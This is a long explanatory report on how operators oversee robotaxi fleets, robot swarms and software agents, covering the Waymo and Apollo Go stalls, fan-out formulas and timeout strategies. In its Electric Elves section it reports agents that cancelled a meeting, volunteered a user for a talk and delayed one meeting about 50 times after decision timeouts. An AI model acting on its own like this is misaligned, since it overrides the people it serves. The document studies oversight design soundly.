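Waymo faced a burst like this on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo ran about 1,000 robotaxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. The cars drive themselves, but when the software can't determine how to proceed, it sends a question to a remote worker, who gives advice without taking control of the car.

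Waymo designs its cars to treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes also asks for confirmation that it is safe to cross. It then waits until a remote worker answers, which this report calls a member halt. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that the answer usually comes promptly.

According to the same filing, some signals were dark by noon, but the cars handled them without notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began bringing some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers slowed, leaving some cars standing at dark junctions. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up parking or recalling the cars. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still off.

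Nearly an hour therefore passed between the surge and the suspension. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had phoned Waymo's chief executive after hearing that cars were blocking emergency vehicles, and asked for the cars to be taken off the road immediately. It isn't clear whether he called before or after Waymo made its decision.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post published three days after the power cut, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It also describes how Waymo stopped the whole fleet, directing the cars to pull over and park, then bringing them back to its depots in waves. This was much safer than leaving cars wherever they had needed human input.

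Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car after the rest. Waymo said some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so dividing 1,593 by 7,000 would not give a failure rate for dark signals.

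City officials described the consequences at a hearing in March 2026. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported at least 63 manual retrievals. It also reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that must be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* quotes Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who co-led the hearing, speaking while officials watched video of fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars.

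At a conference with the state regulator, Waymo had already conceded a "small number of instances" of obstruction, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. The number was small compared with 1,593 stops, but a single stop on an ambulance's route can do more harm than hundreds elsewhere, so the 96% figure is weak evidence of safety.

### Why the queue grew

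Waymo attributed the delays to the spike in requests. Experts interviewed by Axios in the first days suspected that the power cut had also brought down the mobile network. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested that the cars might have had no connection, that they might have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo might have managed its queue badly. He warned that sorting and assigning requests poorly could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would explain.

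The timeline best fits an overloaded queue. The cars coped with dark traffic signals for hours and began to stall in large numbers only when requests for help came in faster than remote workers could answer them. However, the timeline comes from Waymo, which declined to tell the city how many cars each remote worker handled. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, reached a similar view early on, telling Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' own software.

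Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, somebody may have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. A robotaxi fleet is not a heterogeneous team, since the cars are alike and each has its own passengers to carry. During the power cut, however, one stopped car still delayed another because they shared the streets and the remote staff.

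According to Waymo, the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and had worked during smaller outages. When the fleet was small, staff could answer each question quickly. As it grew, the checks could produce more questions than staff could handle. Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre, told Axios that a power cut in California was "not an edge case".

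### What Waymo and the regulators changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo could mark a whole region as blacked out. One decision about the area then gives the cars there more context and replaces many nearly identical confirmation requests. The company also introduced an alert for sudden jumps in requests about dead signals, so that staff could respond earlier. At the March hearing, it apologised for the disruption and described a new triage system for operational problems and more training for the people who answer its emergency hotline. None of these changes sets a limit on how long a car waits for an answer.

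Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in the rules it was drafting. But city officials called the company's responses to emergency services and other city staff unacceptably slow, citing one that took almost an hour.

The state's other robotaxi regulator, the Department of Motor Vehicles, was already working on new rules when the power went out. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced their adoption in April. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and must direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of local officials closing it off. They must also report immobilised vehicles, and the department may limit fleet sizes when public safety requires it. The announcement mentions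 no 30-second limit for remote staff to respond to their own company's waiting cars.

According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Cummings and Koopman argued that fleets above a certain size should need additional permits, to ensure that their operators can handle large-scale failures. Cummings also called for backup remote operations. Extra staff would shorten a queue like December's but would not help cars that had lost their connection.

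### Wuhan and later stalls

Robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, began stopping in the road in Wuhan, China, at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, The Express Tribune (2026) reported, and the police blamed a "system failure". *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published a hundred days later by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that the cars lost contact with the company's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum-risk" routine that stopped them where they were.

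Several other vehicles rear-ended the stalled cars. The police reported no injuries, but one passenger was stranded on an elevated road for nearly two hours. According to AP, a screen in another car displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. The passenger in that car reached an agent with the emergency button and then climbed out. The failure that stopped the cars also left passengers competing for help, and TechNode (2026) reported that others found the button didn't work and the hotline was busy.

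In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the company still hadn't published a detailed cause, so the lost connection is a likely explanation, not an official finding. The same article cites an industry insider who defended stopping as a deliberate safety measure. Smith had questioned that kind of measure after the San Francisco power cut, because a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, may not have reached a safe state.

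As a result of the jam, Apollo Go's cars stayed out of service in Wuhan for four months and then returned only to some outer districts. San Vicente (2026) reported in July, in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, that China was again authorising robotaxis after a suspension of several months. A draft national standard, completed in June, would in effect make a local fallback compulsory by requiring self-driving systems to control the car sensibly by themselves when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

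San Francisco had further trouble with a jam on 4 July 2026. The mayor then wrote to the state's transportation secretary that the manual overrides, which emergency crews need to move halted Waymo cars easily, had reportedly failed to work as designed. He asked for a working override and for proof that fleets can cope with large incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

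When heavy rain flooded streets on 18 November, Waymo acted earlier. It had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Several cars still got stuck and caused jams, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. The smaller fleet presumably left fewer cars to get stuck, but without a count of stops like the one for December, it is hard to tell how much the early decision helped.

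### When stopping is acceptable

These cases all come from public roads, where halting is unusually expensive. It is cheap under four conditions.

- The machine can stay where it is without causing harm or getting in the way.
- The situation will be much the same when the answer arrives.
- No other member needs the halted one in the meantime.
- The operator can keep up with the requests, including those that arrive together.

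A fenced warehouse can meet all four conditions. The floor is level, the public stays outside, and a robot that waits five minutes usually delays a parcel by five minutes. But a robot that stops in the only aisle to the loading bay can hold up all the others.

Many computer tasks can also pause with little harm. A program that reorganises a company's files can save its progress on Friday and continue on Monday. But if somebody can easily undo its changes, going ahead without an answer also does little harm, and the question may not be worth 30 seconds of the operator's time. The case for stopping is clearest when delay does little harm and the action is permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

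In general, a machine should wait for an answer if waiting is expected to do less harm than going ahead without one. That balance can change even for the same question. At a dark junction, a second opinion may well be worth a few seconds' wait. By 5 pm on the day of the power cut, the same request could leave a car standing in traffic for minutes. The car's own sensors couldn't measure the queue of requests, so the company had to recognise the overload and change the rule for all its cars.

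The claim that a team cannot stop for every input is therefore false as a general rule. Twenty robots in a warehouse with one attentive operator could do it. The claim holds when the team's questions take more time than its operators have, which is simple to calculate:

members × minutes per answer / minutes of work between requests > number of operators

For the team of 100, the left-hand side is 100 × 0.5 / 20 = 2.5, so the team needs three operators. If better machines each needed an answer only once an hour, the figure would fall to about 0.8 and one operator could keep up.

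More staff and better machines weaken the claim that the team cannot stop for every human input on an ordinary day, but much less when one event raises the same question across the team. The claim also holds for a team of any size when a stopped machine is itself a danger. A mixed team in a collapsed building is likely to face both problems, because an aftershock can change every robot's surroundings at once while the team's drones are still in the air.

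## How many robots and agents one operator can oversee

Dividing the operator's time by the attention each member needs gives the largest team one person can oversee. This reverses the staffing calculation, and researchers have done it since about 2003, using three terms.

Neglect time is how long a team member works acceptably without the operator's attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must attend to a member before leaving it alone again. Fan-out is the number of members one operator can keep working acceptably.

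According to Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, interaction time includes understanding the robot's situation and deciding what to do, as well as entering the decision. Neglect time depends on what level of performance counts as acceptable. A search robot that has run out of new passages may drive around for another hour, but its neglect time ended when it stopped covering new ground.

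### The fan-out formula

Take the members from the earlier example, which each work for 20 minutes and then need 30 seconds of attention. While one of them works, the operator has 20 minutes for the others, enough for 20 / 0.5 = 40 of them. Counting the first member as well gives 41:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

This agrees with the team of 100, in which 40 members worked while the operator dealt with one more.

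Doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time raises the figure to 81. Long interactions lower it quickly. If a software agent works for 20 minutes and then hands over a change that takes 10 minutes to check, one person can keep only three such agents working.

The formula can also make bad oversight look efficient, because it doesn't account for whether the operator's answers are right. An operator who approves every request within two seconds has a fan-out of 601, even if many of those approvals are wrong.

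### Time lost to waiting

The formula holds only under ideal conditions. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, list its assumptions: the operator answers every request at once, never sits idle while a vehicle needs help, and always turns to the right vehicle.

In reality, vehicles wait. One may stand idle while the operator plans its new route, which already counts as interaction time. It may also wait in a queue, or wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. A revised formula adds these last two delays to the divisor:

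fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 1.5 minutes of waiting, the result is 20 / (0.5 + 1.5) + 1 = 11, about a quarter of the original figure.

Whether 11 is the right answer depends on what the operator does during those 90 seconds. If the operator spends them searching the screen for the source of an alarm, each member takes up two minutes of the operator's time, and 11 is correct. If the operator spends them answering other members, the formula counts the same minutes twice, and 11 is too low. In that case, if requests come at random moments and answers average 30 seconds but vary in length, a standard queueing calculation shows that the average wait reaches 90 seconds only when the team has about 36 members, of whom about 33 are working at any moment.

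### A test with people

Crandall and Cummings checked the formulas against the behaviour of 12 people directing two, four, six or eight simulated robots through a maze. The robots had eight minutes to carry as many objects as possible out of the maze before it "blew up" with any robot still inside. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map, which stood in for identifying something in a camera picture.

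The number of objects collected rose as teams grew to six robots, then levelled off. Teams of six and eight also lost more robots than smaller teams. Teams of four to six robots did best, but none of the four prediction methods reliably gave that range. The simple formula gave higher predictions when its measurements came from larger teams. The version with waiting time gave steadier predictions, but they were too low, as expected if it counts some minutes twice.

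The simple formula failed because neglect time depended on the operator as well as the robot. Operators with two robots had time to spare and kept adjusting routes, which shortened the periods when the robots worked alone. Operators with eight robots left them alone for longer, partly because they sent the robots deeper into the maze. Fan-out calculated from a test with two robots may therefore be wrong for a larger team.

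Participants also became worse at choosing which robot to help as the team grew. This problem was in addition to any queueing delay, because even an operator who is always busy can be helping the wrong robot.

The robots in this test were identical, worked independently and always knew their positions, so the four-to-six range is weak evidence about other systems. Sycara and Lewis's *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams* cites experiments in which performance per robot fell smoothly as teams grew, so fan-out is not a sharp limit.

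### Spare capacity

An operator with 41 members has no free time. If requests come at random moments, each waits about 2 minutes 20 seconds on average, and about 36 members are working at any moment instead of 40. An operator who must also handle bursts of requests needs a team much smaller than the calculated fan-out.

*Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo) provides some evidence that a lower fan-out, meaning fewer robots per operator, can improve oversight. In the study, 48 people cleared simulated explosives, 16 alone and the rest in pairs. Some had six robots that sniffed for bombs inside buildings. Others also had eight robots that swept for mines outdoors and needed less attention. A "commander" sent questions about the surroundings every 12 or 13 seconds.

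People in pairs each controlled over a third fewer robots than people working alone. With both kinds of robot, a pair found only slightly more mines in 20 minutes than a single operator (about 30 compared with 28). But each member of a pair answered 42% more of the commander's questions and reported 27% less time pressure. Pairs were more able to deal with tasks besides controlling their robots, a benefit that fan-out and the number of mines found don't measure.

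The score gave no credit for answering questions, so the experiment can't show how useful that ability was. The easy mines lay near building entrances, which probably also limited the advantage of having two operators. Pairs found more mines when one partner concentrated on the mine-sweepers (correlation 0.89). This suggests that each operator of a mixed team could look after one kind of machine.

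### Mixed teams compared with uniform ones

The basic formula assumes identical members. In a mixed team, each member needs a share of the operator's time equal to its interaction time divided by the sum of its interaction time and neglect time. One operator can keep up only if these shares add up to less than 100%.

Nehme and Cummings simulated four teams of three vehicles, with software in place of a human operator. Each interaction with a vehicle took about 10 seconds. The uniform team had three drones taking pictures, each of which could run for about 60 seconds without attention (its neglect time). A boat taking pictures could run for 30 seconds, and a drone relaying messages for 120. The simulated operator lost extra time whenever it switched to a vehicle of a different type or with a different task.

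The results below are for an operator who left each vehicle alone until it needed attention. The shares are calculated from the settings and exclude the time lost in switching.

| Team | Neglect times in seconds | Share of operator's time needed | Performance compared with the uniform team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three picture drones | 60, 60, 60 | 43% | – |
| Two picture drones and a boat | 30, 60, 60 | 54% | Worse |
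| Two picture drones and a relay drone | 60, 60, 120 | 36% | No significant difference |
| A boat, a picture drone and a relay drone | 30, 60, 120 | 47% | Worse |

Mixing vehicle types did not always lower performance. The relay drone needed little attention, which freed some of the operator's time, but switching between vehicles seems to have used up that time. When the simulated operator attended to vehicles more often than they needed, the team with the relay drone did better than the uniform team. Such micromanagement usually lowered performance, though, because it kept the operator busier.

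Nehme and Cummings blamed switching costs for the most varied team's poor result, saying that its average neglect time was the same as the uniform team's. But by their own settings, the varied team's average was 70 seconds and the uniform team's was 60. The varied team demanded more of the operator despite its longer average, because the boat added more requests than the relay drone removed. Averaging neglect times hides this, so a designer should instead add up each vehicle's share of the operator's time.

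The researchers chose the switching times in the simulation, so it can't show how long switching takes in practice. But Nehme and Cummings cite earlier work with people in which switching between vehicles could take substantial time. An operator who goes from a drone to a walking robot has to recall how each one moves and stops, and where it is.

### How effort grows with the team

Fan-out makes sense when each extra team member adds about the same amount of work for the operator. Sycara and Lewis point out that this is true of only some commands.

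Drawing a search area on a map takes an operator the same effort for 5 drones as for 50, provided the drones can divide the area among themselves. This approach requires more autonomous drones and reduces the operator's influence over them. In large swarms whose members follow simple local rules, designers fix much of the behaviour in advance, and the operator may find it hard to change during a run.

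An operator has to approve targets or check possible survivors one robot at a time, so doubling the number of robots doubles the work. Extra operators can easily share this kind of work because each robot's problem is separate.

An operator's effort grows faster than the team when the operator has to coordinate the members personally. Sycara and Lewis give the example of two robots pushing a box. When one pushes its corner, the box turns, so the operator has to get the other to straighten it, and then the first needs attention again. The number of pairs that could get in each other's way also grows quickly, from 10 with five robots to 45 with ten. Dividing the robots between two operators doesn't remove the problem, because the operators then have to coordinate with each other.

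One team can require all three kinds of effort within a few minutes. Ordering a building search may take the operator the same effort for any number of robots, checking what they find takes more effort with each added robot, and two robots blocking each other in a doorway need a solution that accounts for both. A claim that someone "controlled 100 robots" therefore means little unless it also describes what the person had to do for them.

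### A hundred machines at Fort Campbell

The most detailed field evidence comes from *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023), which measured the workload of operators in OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms of drones and ground robots for urban combat. The programme's final field exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base.

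The machines searched the town for printed tags that stood for things like civilians, explosives and enemy fighters. Some tags could disable a robot until a "medic" revived it. One operator, the swarm commander, worked in a building with no direct view of the robots, wore a virtual-reality headset and mostly gave orders to groups. On the main days, the team had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

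Two commanders took turns, in shifts of one to three and a half hours. Sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software turned these readings into a workload score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload. Adams and colleagues collected 12,181 usable scores over 12 shifts. About 3% of them (377) indicated overload, and none indicated underload.

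Some stretches were harder than the average. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the plan was to launch all 91 real vehicles at once and keep as many moving as possible. During those first 35 minutes, 16% of the scores showed overload. The longest overload of the shift lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds and came after the visitors had left, while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still active, which were out of action and how many drones needed new batteries.

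The longest overload in any shift lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds. It came the next day, when the radio network was failing and the team had just restarted the system with only 30 simulated vehicles. The failing network kept the commander continuously overloaded for longer than the launch of 91 real machines had, although the highest single score of the exercise came during that launch.

Later in that shift, the team launched real drones in strong wind, and some of an older model began falling out of the sky almost at once. The commander's display wasn't receiving the drones' positions, and the commander couldn't recall the drones until it did. The recall began about six minutes after the launch. Until then, the commander had full authority over the drones but lacked the information and working controls to use it. Yet only 6% of the shift's workload scores showed overload.

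The commanders' accounts also suggest that their effort depended on how well the software worked. Normally, they could order a survey of a building and let the system choose the drones. When real and simulated drones were mixed, the system sometimes assigned real ones at the wrong moment, which could have endangered the safety crew on the ground. The commander then had to pick simulated drones individually, so the effort of giving an order, which had been the same for any number of drones, now increased with each one. One commander said "we were flying blind" on another occasion, when the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date while the team kept assigning tasks.

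### What the workload scores leave open

Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise 100 mixed robots. Their study shows that two experts could direct such a team for hours with mostly moderate estimated workload. But both had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017, so the study does not show how a newly trained operator would manage.

Some of the scores are also indirect. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using a model of a person supervising one large drone. This is a serious gap because the job is largely visual. The noise meter failed during every shift, some speech data were missing, and stress seems to have raised the estimates of physical effort. These errors may partly cancel out, but the 3% figure is an estimate for these shifts and shouldn't be treated as a general rate.

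The study also didn't measure safety. It didn't count the dangerous acts that the commander prevented or missed, or compare the team with smaller ones. Moderate workload scores can mean that the operator is in control, but an operator who has stopped checking would also produce them. The commander had help from safety observers who watched the machines in the field, people who changed batteries, and a team leader who passed on instructions.

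In the last shift, both commanders worked together, with 140 real vehicles in the launch area and 50 simulated ones. The commander whose workload the researchers measured was not overloaded and found the arrangement easier. The other felt busier, partly from having to explain plans and work out who had caused what near the boundary between their areas.

A second OFFSET team, led by Northrop Grumman, reported that one user controlled even more machines at the same event, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, for a total of 174 (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*). This is good evidence that the network and software could carry one person's orders to that many machines, but it doesn't show how much that person could notice about any one of them.

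### When the team changes size

During the exercise, the number of active vehicles rose and fell as batteries ran down and robots went out of action. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how such changes affect the person watching. The 34 participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared during each clip, and the participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

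In the first of two studies, 16 people watched clips of drone swarms that either stayed the same size from one clip to the next or changed by two drones. When a swarm had just grown, they generally rated their workload the same as or lower than when it had already been that size in the previous clip. When it had just shrunk, they rated their workload the same or higher, as if some of the earlier strain remained. Their accuracy hardly changed.

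The other 18 people saw changes of 4 to 16 drones. Changes of four produced much the same pattern in the ratings, but larger changes did not. Accuracy now fell after increases of eight or more and improved slightly after decreases of that size. Some participants described sudden increases as stressful.

If these results carry over to real teams, a supervisor who needs to give an operator 12 more drones should add them a few at a time. An operator who has just lost half the team may also need a moment before taking on another task. But the effects on workload were modest, and the participants only watched, without giving orders or solving problems. In a real system, software could also report a missing drone. The drop in accuracy after large increases is more worrying for safety, because many robots may rejoin the team at once just when one of them has a problem.

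### Robotaxi staffing and drone rules

Companies that operate robotaxis have had to decide how many cars to assign to each remote assistant. Cruise, which General Motors later closed, said in 2023 that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that its cars were receiving remote help 2 to 4% of the time. At that rate, an assistant working without a break could have served 25 to 50 cars, so Cruise had some spare capacity, though perhaps not much on a busy day.

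Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, or fewer counting only the cars on the road. This ratio may be adequate on an ordinary day but may fall short when many cars request help at once, as happened during the San Francisco power cut.

Part 107, the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules for small drones, bars a person from piloting more than one drone at a time without a waiver. Companies that stage light shows with hundreds of drones rely on these waivers. The limit is simple to enforce, but it applies equally to a drone that needs constant steering and one that flies a planned route and lands by itself.

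A newer rule, Part 108, would cover routine flights beyond the operator's sight. The agency's August 2025 proposal would move much of the responsibility from the individual pilot to the company. According to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, companies would have to employ an operations supervisor for overall safety and flight coordinators to monitor individual flights. Flight coordinators would not need a traditional pilot's certificate, and the requirements would be stricter over crowds than over open country. The proposed requirements also include limits on flight coordinators, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025).

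The FAA sent the final text of its Part 108 rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still under federal review on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). For now, an American company that wants one person to fly several small drones under Part 107 needs a waiver.

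## Passing a decision to the operator with a time limit and a fallback

Designers must choose how long a machine waits for the operator before it uses a fallback, and what that fallback is. Researchers in California let software agents manage their meetings and found that both choices are easy to get wrong.

### The Electric Elves

In 2000, about ten people at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute began using a system called Electric Elves. Each person had an agent named Friday, which could delay its user's meetings, volunteer the user to give a talk and order lunch (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, 2002). Friday asked its user questions through a dialog box on a workstation or a handheld device. The agents depended on one another because people waste time when they don't all arrive at a meeting together.

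In the first version, Friday learned from its user's past choices what to do and when to ask the user. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for a reply, so colleagues were left in the meeting room not knowing whether the user was coming.

The researchers then added a time limit. If the user hadn't answered within five minutes, Friday made the decision itself. This worked better at first, but when the agents began running around the clock, there were new failures:

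- One Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give, also after a time limit ran out.
- A third delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

An agent asks a person because the person is likely to decide better, and the agent is no better at deciding after five minutes without an answer. The time limit kept colleagues from waiting, but they had to accept Friday's guess. Delaying the meeting was a sensible way to give the user more time, but Friday chose each delay without considering how much trouble the whole series would cause.

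### Transfer-of-control strategies

The researchers' solution was to have Friday plan the whole sequence in advance. A transfer-of-control strategy sets out who may make a decision, for how long, and what happens if no answer comes. Scerri and colleagues write these strategies as strings of letters:

- A means that the agent decides at once.
- H means that the agent hands the decision to the human and waits as long as necessary.
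- H(5)A means that the human has five minutes, after which the agent makes a fallback decision.
- D is an act that buys time by changing the team's arrangements, such as delaying a meeting.

The letters can be combined into longer strategies. With H(5)DH(10)A, Friday would ask its user, delay the meeting if the user didn't answer within five minutes, wait another ten minutes for an answer, and then decide for itself.

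A search robot could use the same strategy at a fork in a tunnel. It asks the operator which passage to take and, if no answer comes, swaps places in the search order with another robot to gain time. The other robot must then change its plans, but this may be better than choosing the wrong passage or standing still.

In this notation, the original Friday always followed H when it asked, and the revised one always followed H(5)A. Scerri and colleagues argue that no single strategy is best for every decision, so the agent needs a way to compare them.

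### What a strategy is worth

The comparison rests on four ingredients:

- **Decision quality:** how good the human's decision is likely to be (Q_H), and how good the agent's is (Q_A), including the harm from mistakes.
- **Chance of an answer:** how likely the human is to reply at each moment t, written p(t).
- **Wait cost:** what the team has lost if nobody has decided by time t, written W(t).
- **Buying time:** what a D act costs, and how far it sets back the growth of the wait cost.

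For the strategy "human first, then agent at time T", the expected value is:

value of H(T)A = ∫ from 0 to T of p(t) × [Q_H − W(t)] dt + (chance of no answer by T) × [Q_A − W(T)]

The integral covers the cases in which the human answers in time. For each possible moment, it takes the quality of the human's decision minus the wait cost up to then, and weights the difference by the chance of an answer at that moment. The last term covers the cases in which the agent has to decide, and it includes the full wait cost up to T.

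Suppose the human's decisions are worth 10 and the agent's 6. Answers arrive at random, after 2 minutes on average, at a rate of 0.5 per minute however long the agent has already waited. The penalty for waiting t minutes is t²/2, which is small at first and then grows increasingly fast.

If the agent acts at once, the result is worth 6. If it waits until the operator answers, it always gets a decision worth 10, but some answers take so long that the delay reduces the value by 4 on average, which again leaves 6. Setting a time limit on the wait gives a result worth more than 6.

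| Time limit | Chance that the human decides | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| None: the agent acts at once | 0% | 6.0 |
| 1 minute | 39% | 7.2 |
| 2 minutes | 63% | 7.5 |
| 5 minutes | 92% | 6.8 |
| 10 minutes | 99% | 6.1 |
| The agent waits for ever | 100% | 6.0 |

With the best time limit, two minutes, the agent decides more than a third of the time. A five-minute limit would let the human make nearly all the decisions, but the team would lose more from the longer waits than it would gain from the better decisions.

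### When to stop waiting

The two-minute limit follows from a simple comparison. If the agent waits a moment longer, an answer may arrive and improve the decision by Q_H − Q_A. Meanwhile, the wait cost grows. The agent should therefore stop waiting when:

growth of the wait cost = answer rate × (Q_H − Q_A)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 4 = 2 per minute. The penalty for waiting t minutes is t²/2, which grows by t per minute, so the two sides are equal after 2 minutes.

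If the loss from waiting grows at a steady rate, the better choice between waiting and acting stays the same however long the agent has already waited. At a loss of 1 per minute, the agent should keep waiting until the operator answers, which yields 10 − 2 = 8. At 3 per minute, waiting would yield only 10 − 6 = 4, so the agent should act at once and take the 6. In either case, a time limit gives a result between those of acting at once and waiting for ever. A robot in an empty tunnel that loses a little searching time each minute may therefore have no reason to set a time limit.

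That conclusion depends on a constant answer rate, but the expected rate falls over time if the operator may be absent. Suppose each minute of waiting loses 1 unit of value, and there is a 20% chance that the request never reached the operator. This becomes more likely as the silence continues, and after about 2.8 minutes the chance that the operator has the request has fallen from 80% to 50%. The expected answer rate is then 0.25 per minute, so the expected gain from waiting has dropped to 1 unit per minute, equal to the loss, and the agent should decide. A robot with a poor radio link therefore needs a time limit even when waiting does little harm.

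For other machines, the harm from waiting rises suddenly. A hovering drone loses little by waiting until it has just enough battery to fly home, but if it waits longer, it could crash. It should stop waiting before its battery falls that low, whatever the average time for an answer.

A D act can be worthwhile despite its penalty because it slows the growth of the wait cost. In the original example, suppose that after two minutes of silence the agent can accept a penalty of 0.5 to make the wait cost grow as slowly as it did at the start. Giving the human two more minutes then raises the strategy's expected value from 7.5 to about 7.8. If the penalty were more than about 1.5, the agent would do better to decide at once.

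### How Friday chose a strategy

The new version of Friday chose its strategies with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. The model lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads to each next situation, and the rewards and penalties along the way. A standard algorithm then repeatedly improves its estimate of each situation's value until it finds the best action for every situation. The resulting table is called a policy.

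For each meeting, the model had 2,800 situations, each combining details such as the time, the user's location, earlier delays and any reply. Friday could ask, wait, delay the meeting by various amounts, or announce that the user would or wouldn't attend. The rewards reflected the value of the meeting and of the user's presence there, with penalties for interrupting the user, keeping colleagues waiting and changing the schedule.

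Users' location affected how quickly they answered. They took about five minutes on average at a workstation, but about an hour on a handheld device. When a user left the office, Friday could switch to the part of the policy that suited slower answers.

Scerri and colleagues calculated scores for Friday's strategies using assumed penalties. When the user was in the office and had an active part in a small meeting, acting at once scored 14.8, waiting forever scored −277, and asking first and deciding later scored 41.9. When the user was away from the department and only had to listen at a large meeting, asking first scored 14.6, the same as acting at once, because the user was unlikely to answer in time.

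Planning ahead also prevented a repeat of the 50 delays. The model penalized each further delay of the same meeting more heavily, so one long delay scored better than many short ones, and it ruled out a fourth delay.

### Months of use and experiments

The agents ran day and night from June to December 2000 and monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of the delays by itself. The agents chose the speaker for five of seven research presentations, and a person chose the other two. After the new method replaced the old one, Friday never repeated the serious failures. Its remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too early.

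This is good evidence that planned strategies worked better than a fixed five-minute limit in that office. It is weaker evidence of their quality in general, since the designers were among the users and nobody knew for certain what the best decision would have been. The agents also led some users to come to meetings a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting.

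To see whether longer strategies were useful elsewhere, the researchers generated random problems with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. One of them could always answer at once but made the worst decisions. In 70% of cases, the best strategy passed the decision on more than once. If the penalty for waiting grew very slowly, it was usually best to give the decision to the most capable decision-maker and wait. If the penalty grew quickly, it was usually best to give that decision-maker a short time and then act. The longer strategies were most useful when the penalty grew at a rate between these two extremes.

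Simple strategies were enough for some tasks. The choice of a speaker followed much the same pattern every time, so the researchers replaced the full model with three lines of code that implemented "human first, then agent". In tests on three past choices, this code closed the bidding at roughly the same time as the full model.

As the researchers raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, Friday at first asked its user in more situations and then in fewer. When the penalty was small, a mistake by Friday did little harm, so there was little benefit in asking. When it was very large, a slow reply would have done too much harm, so Friday made the decision itself, even though it was likely to decide badly. This is troubling for safety because a robot that followed the same reasoning would be least likely to consult its operator in an emergency.

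### Limits set by the user

Users could restrict Friday's choices by forbidding or requiring particular actions or situations. Some users forbade Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime. Users who always answered questions in the office could forbid every action except asking them, whenever a meeting was due and they were at their desks.

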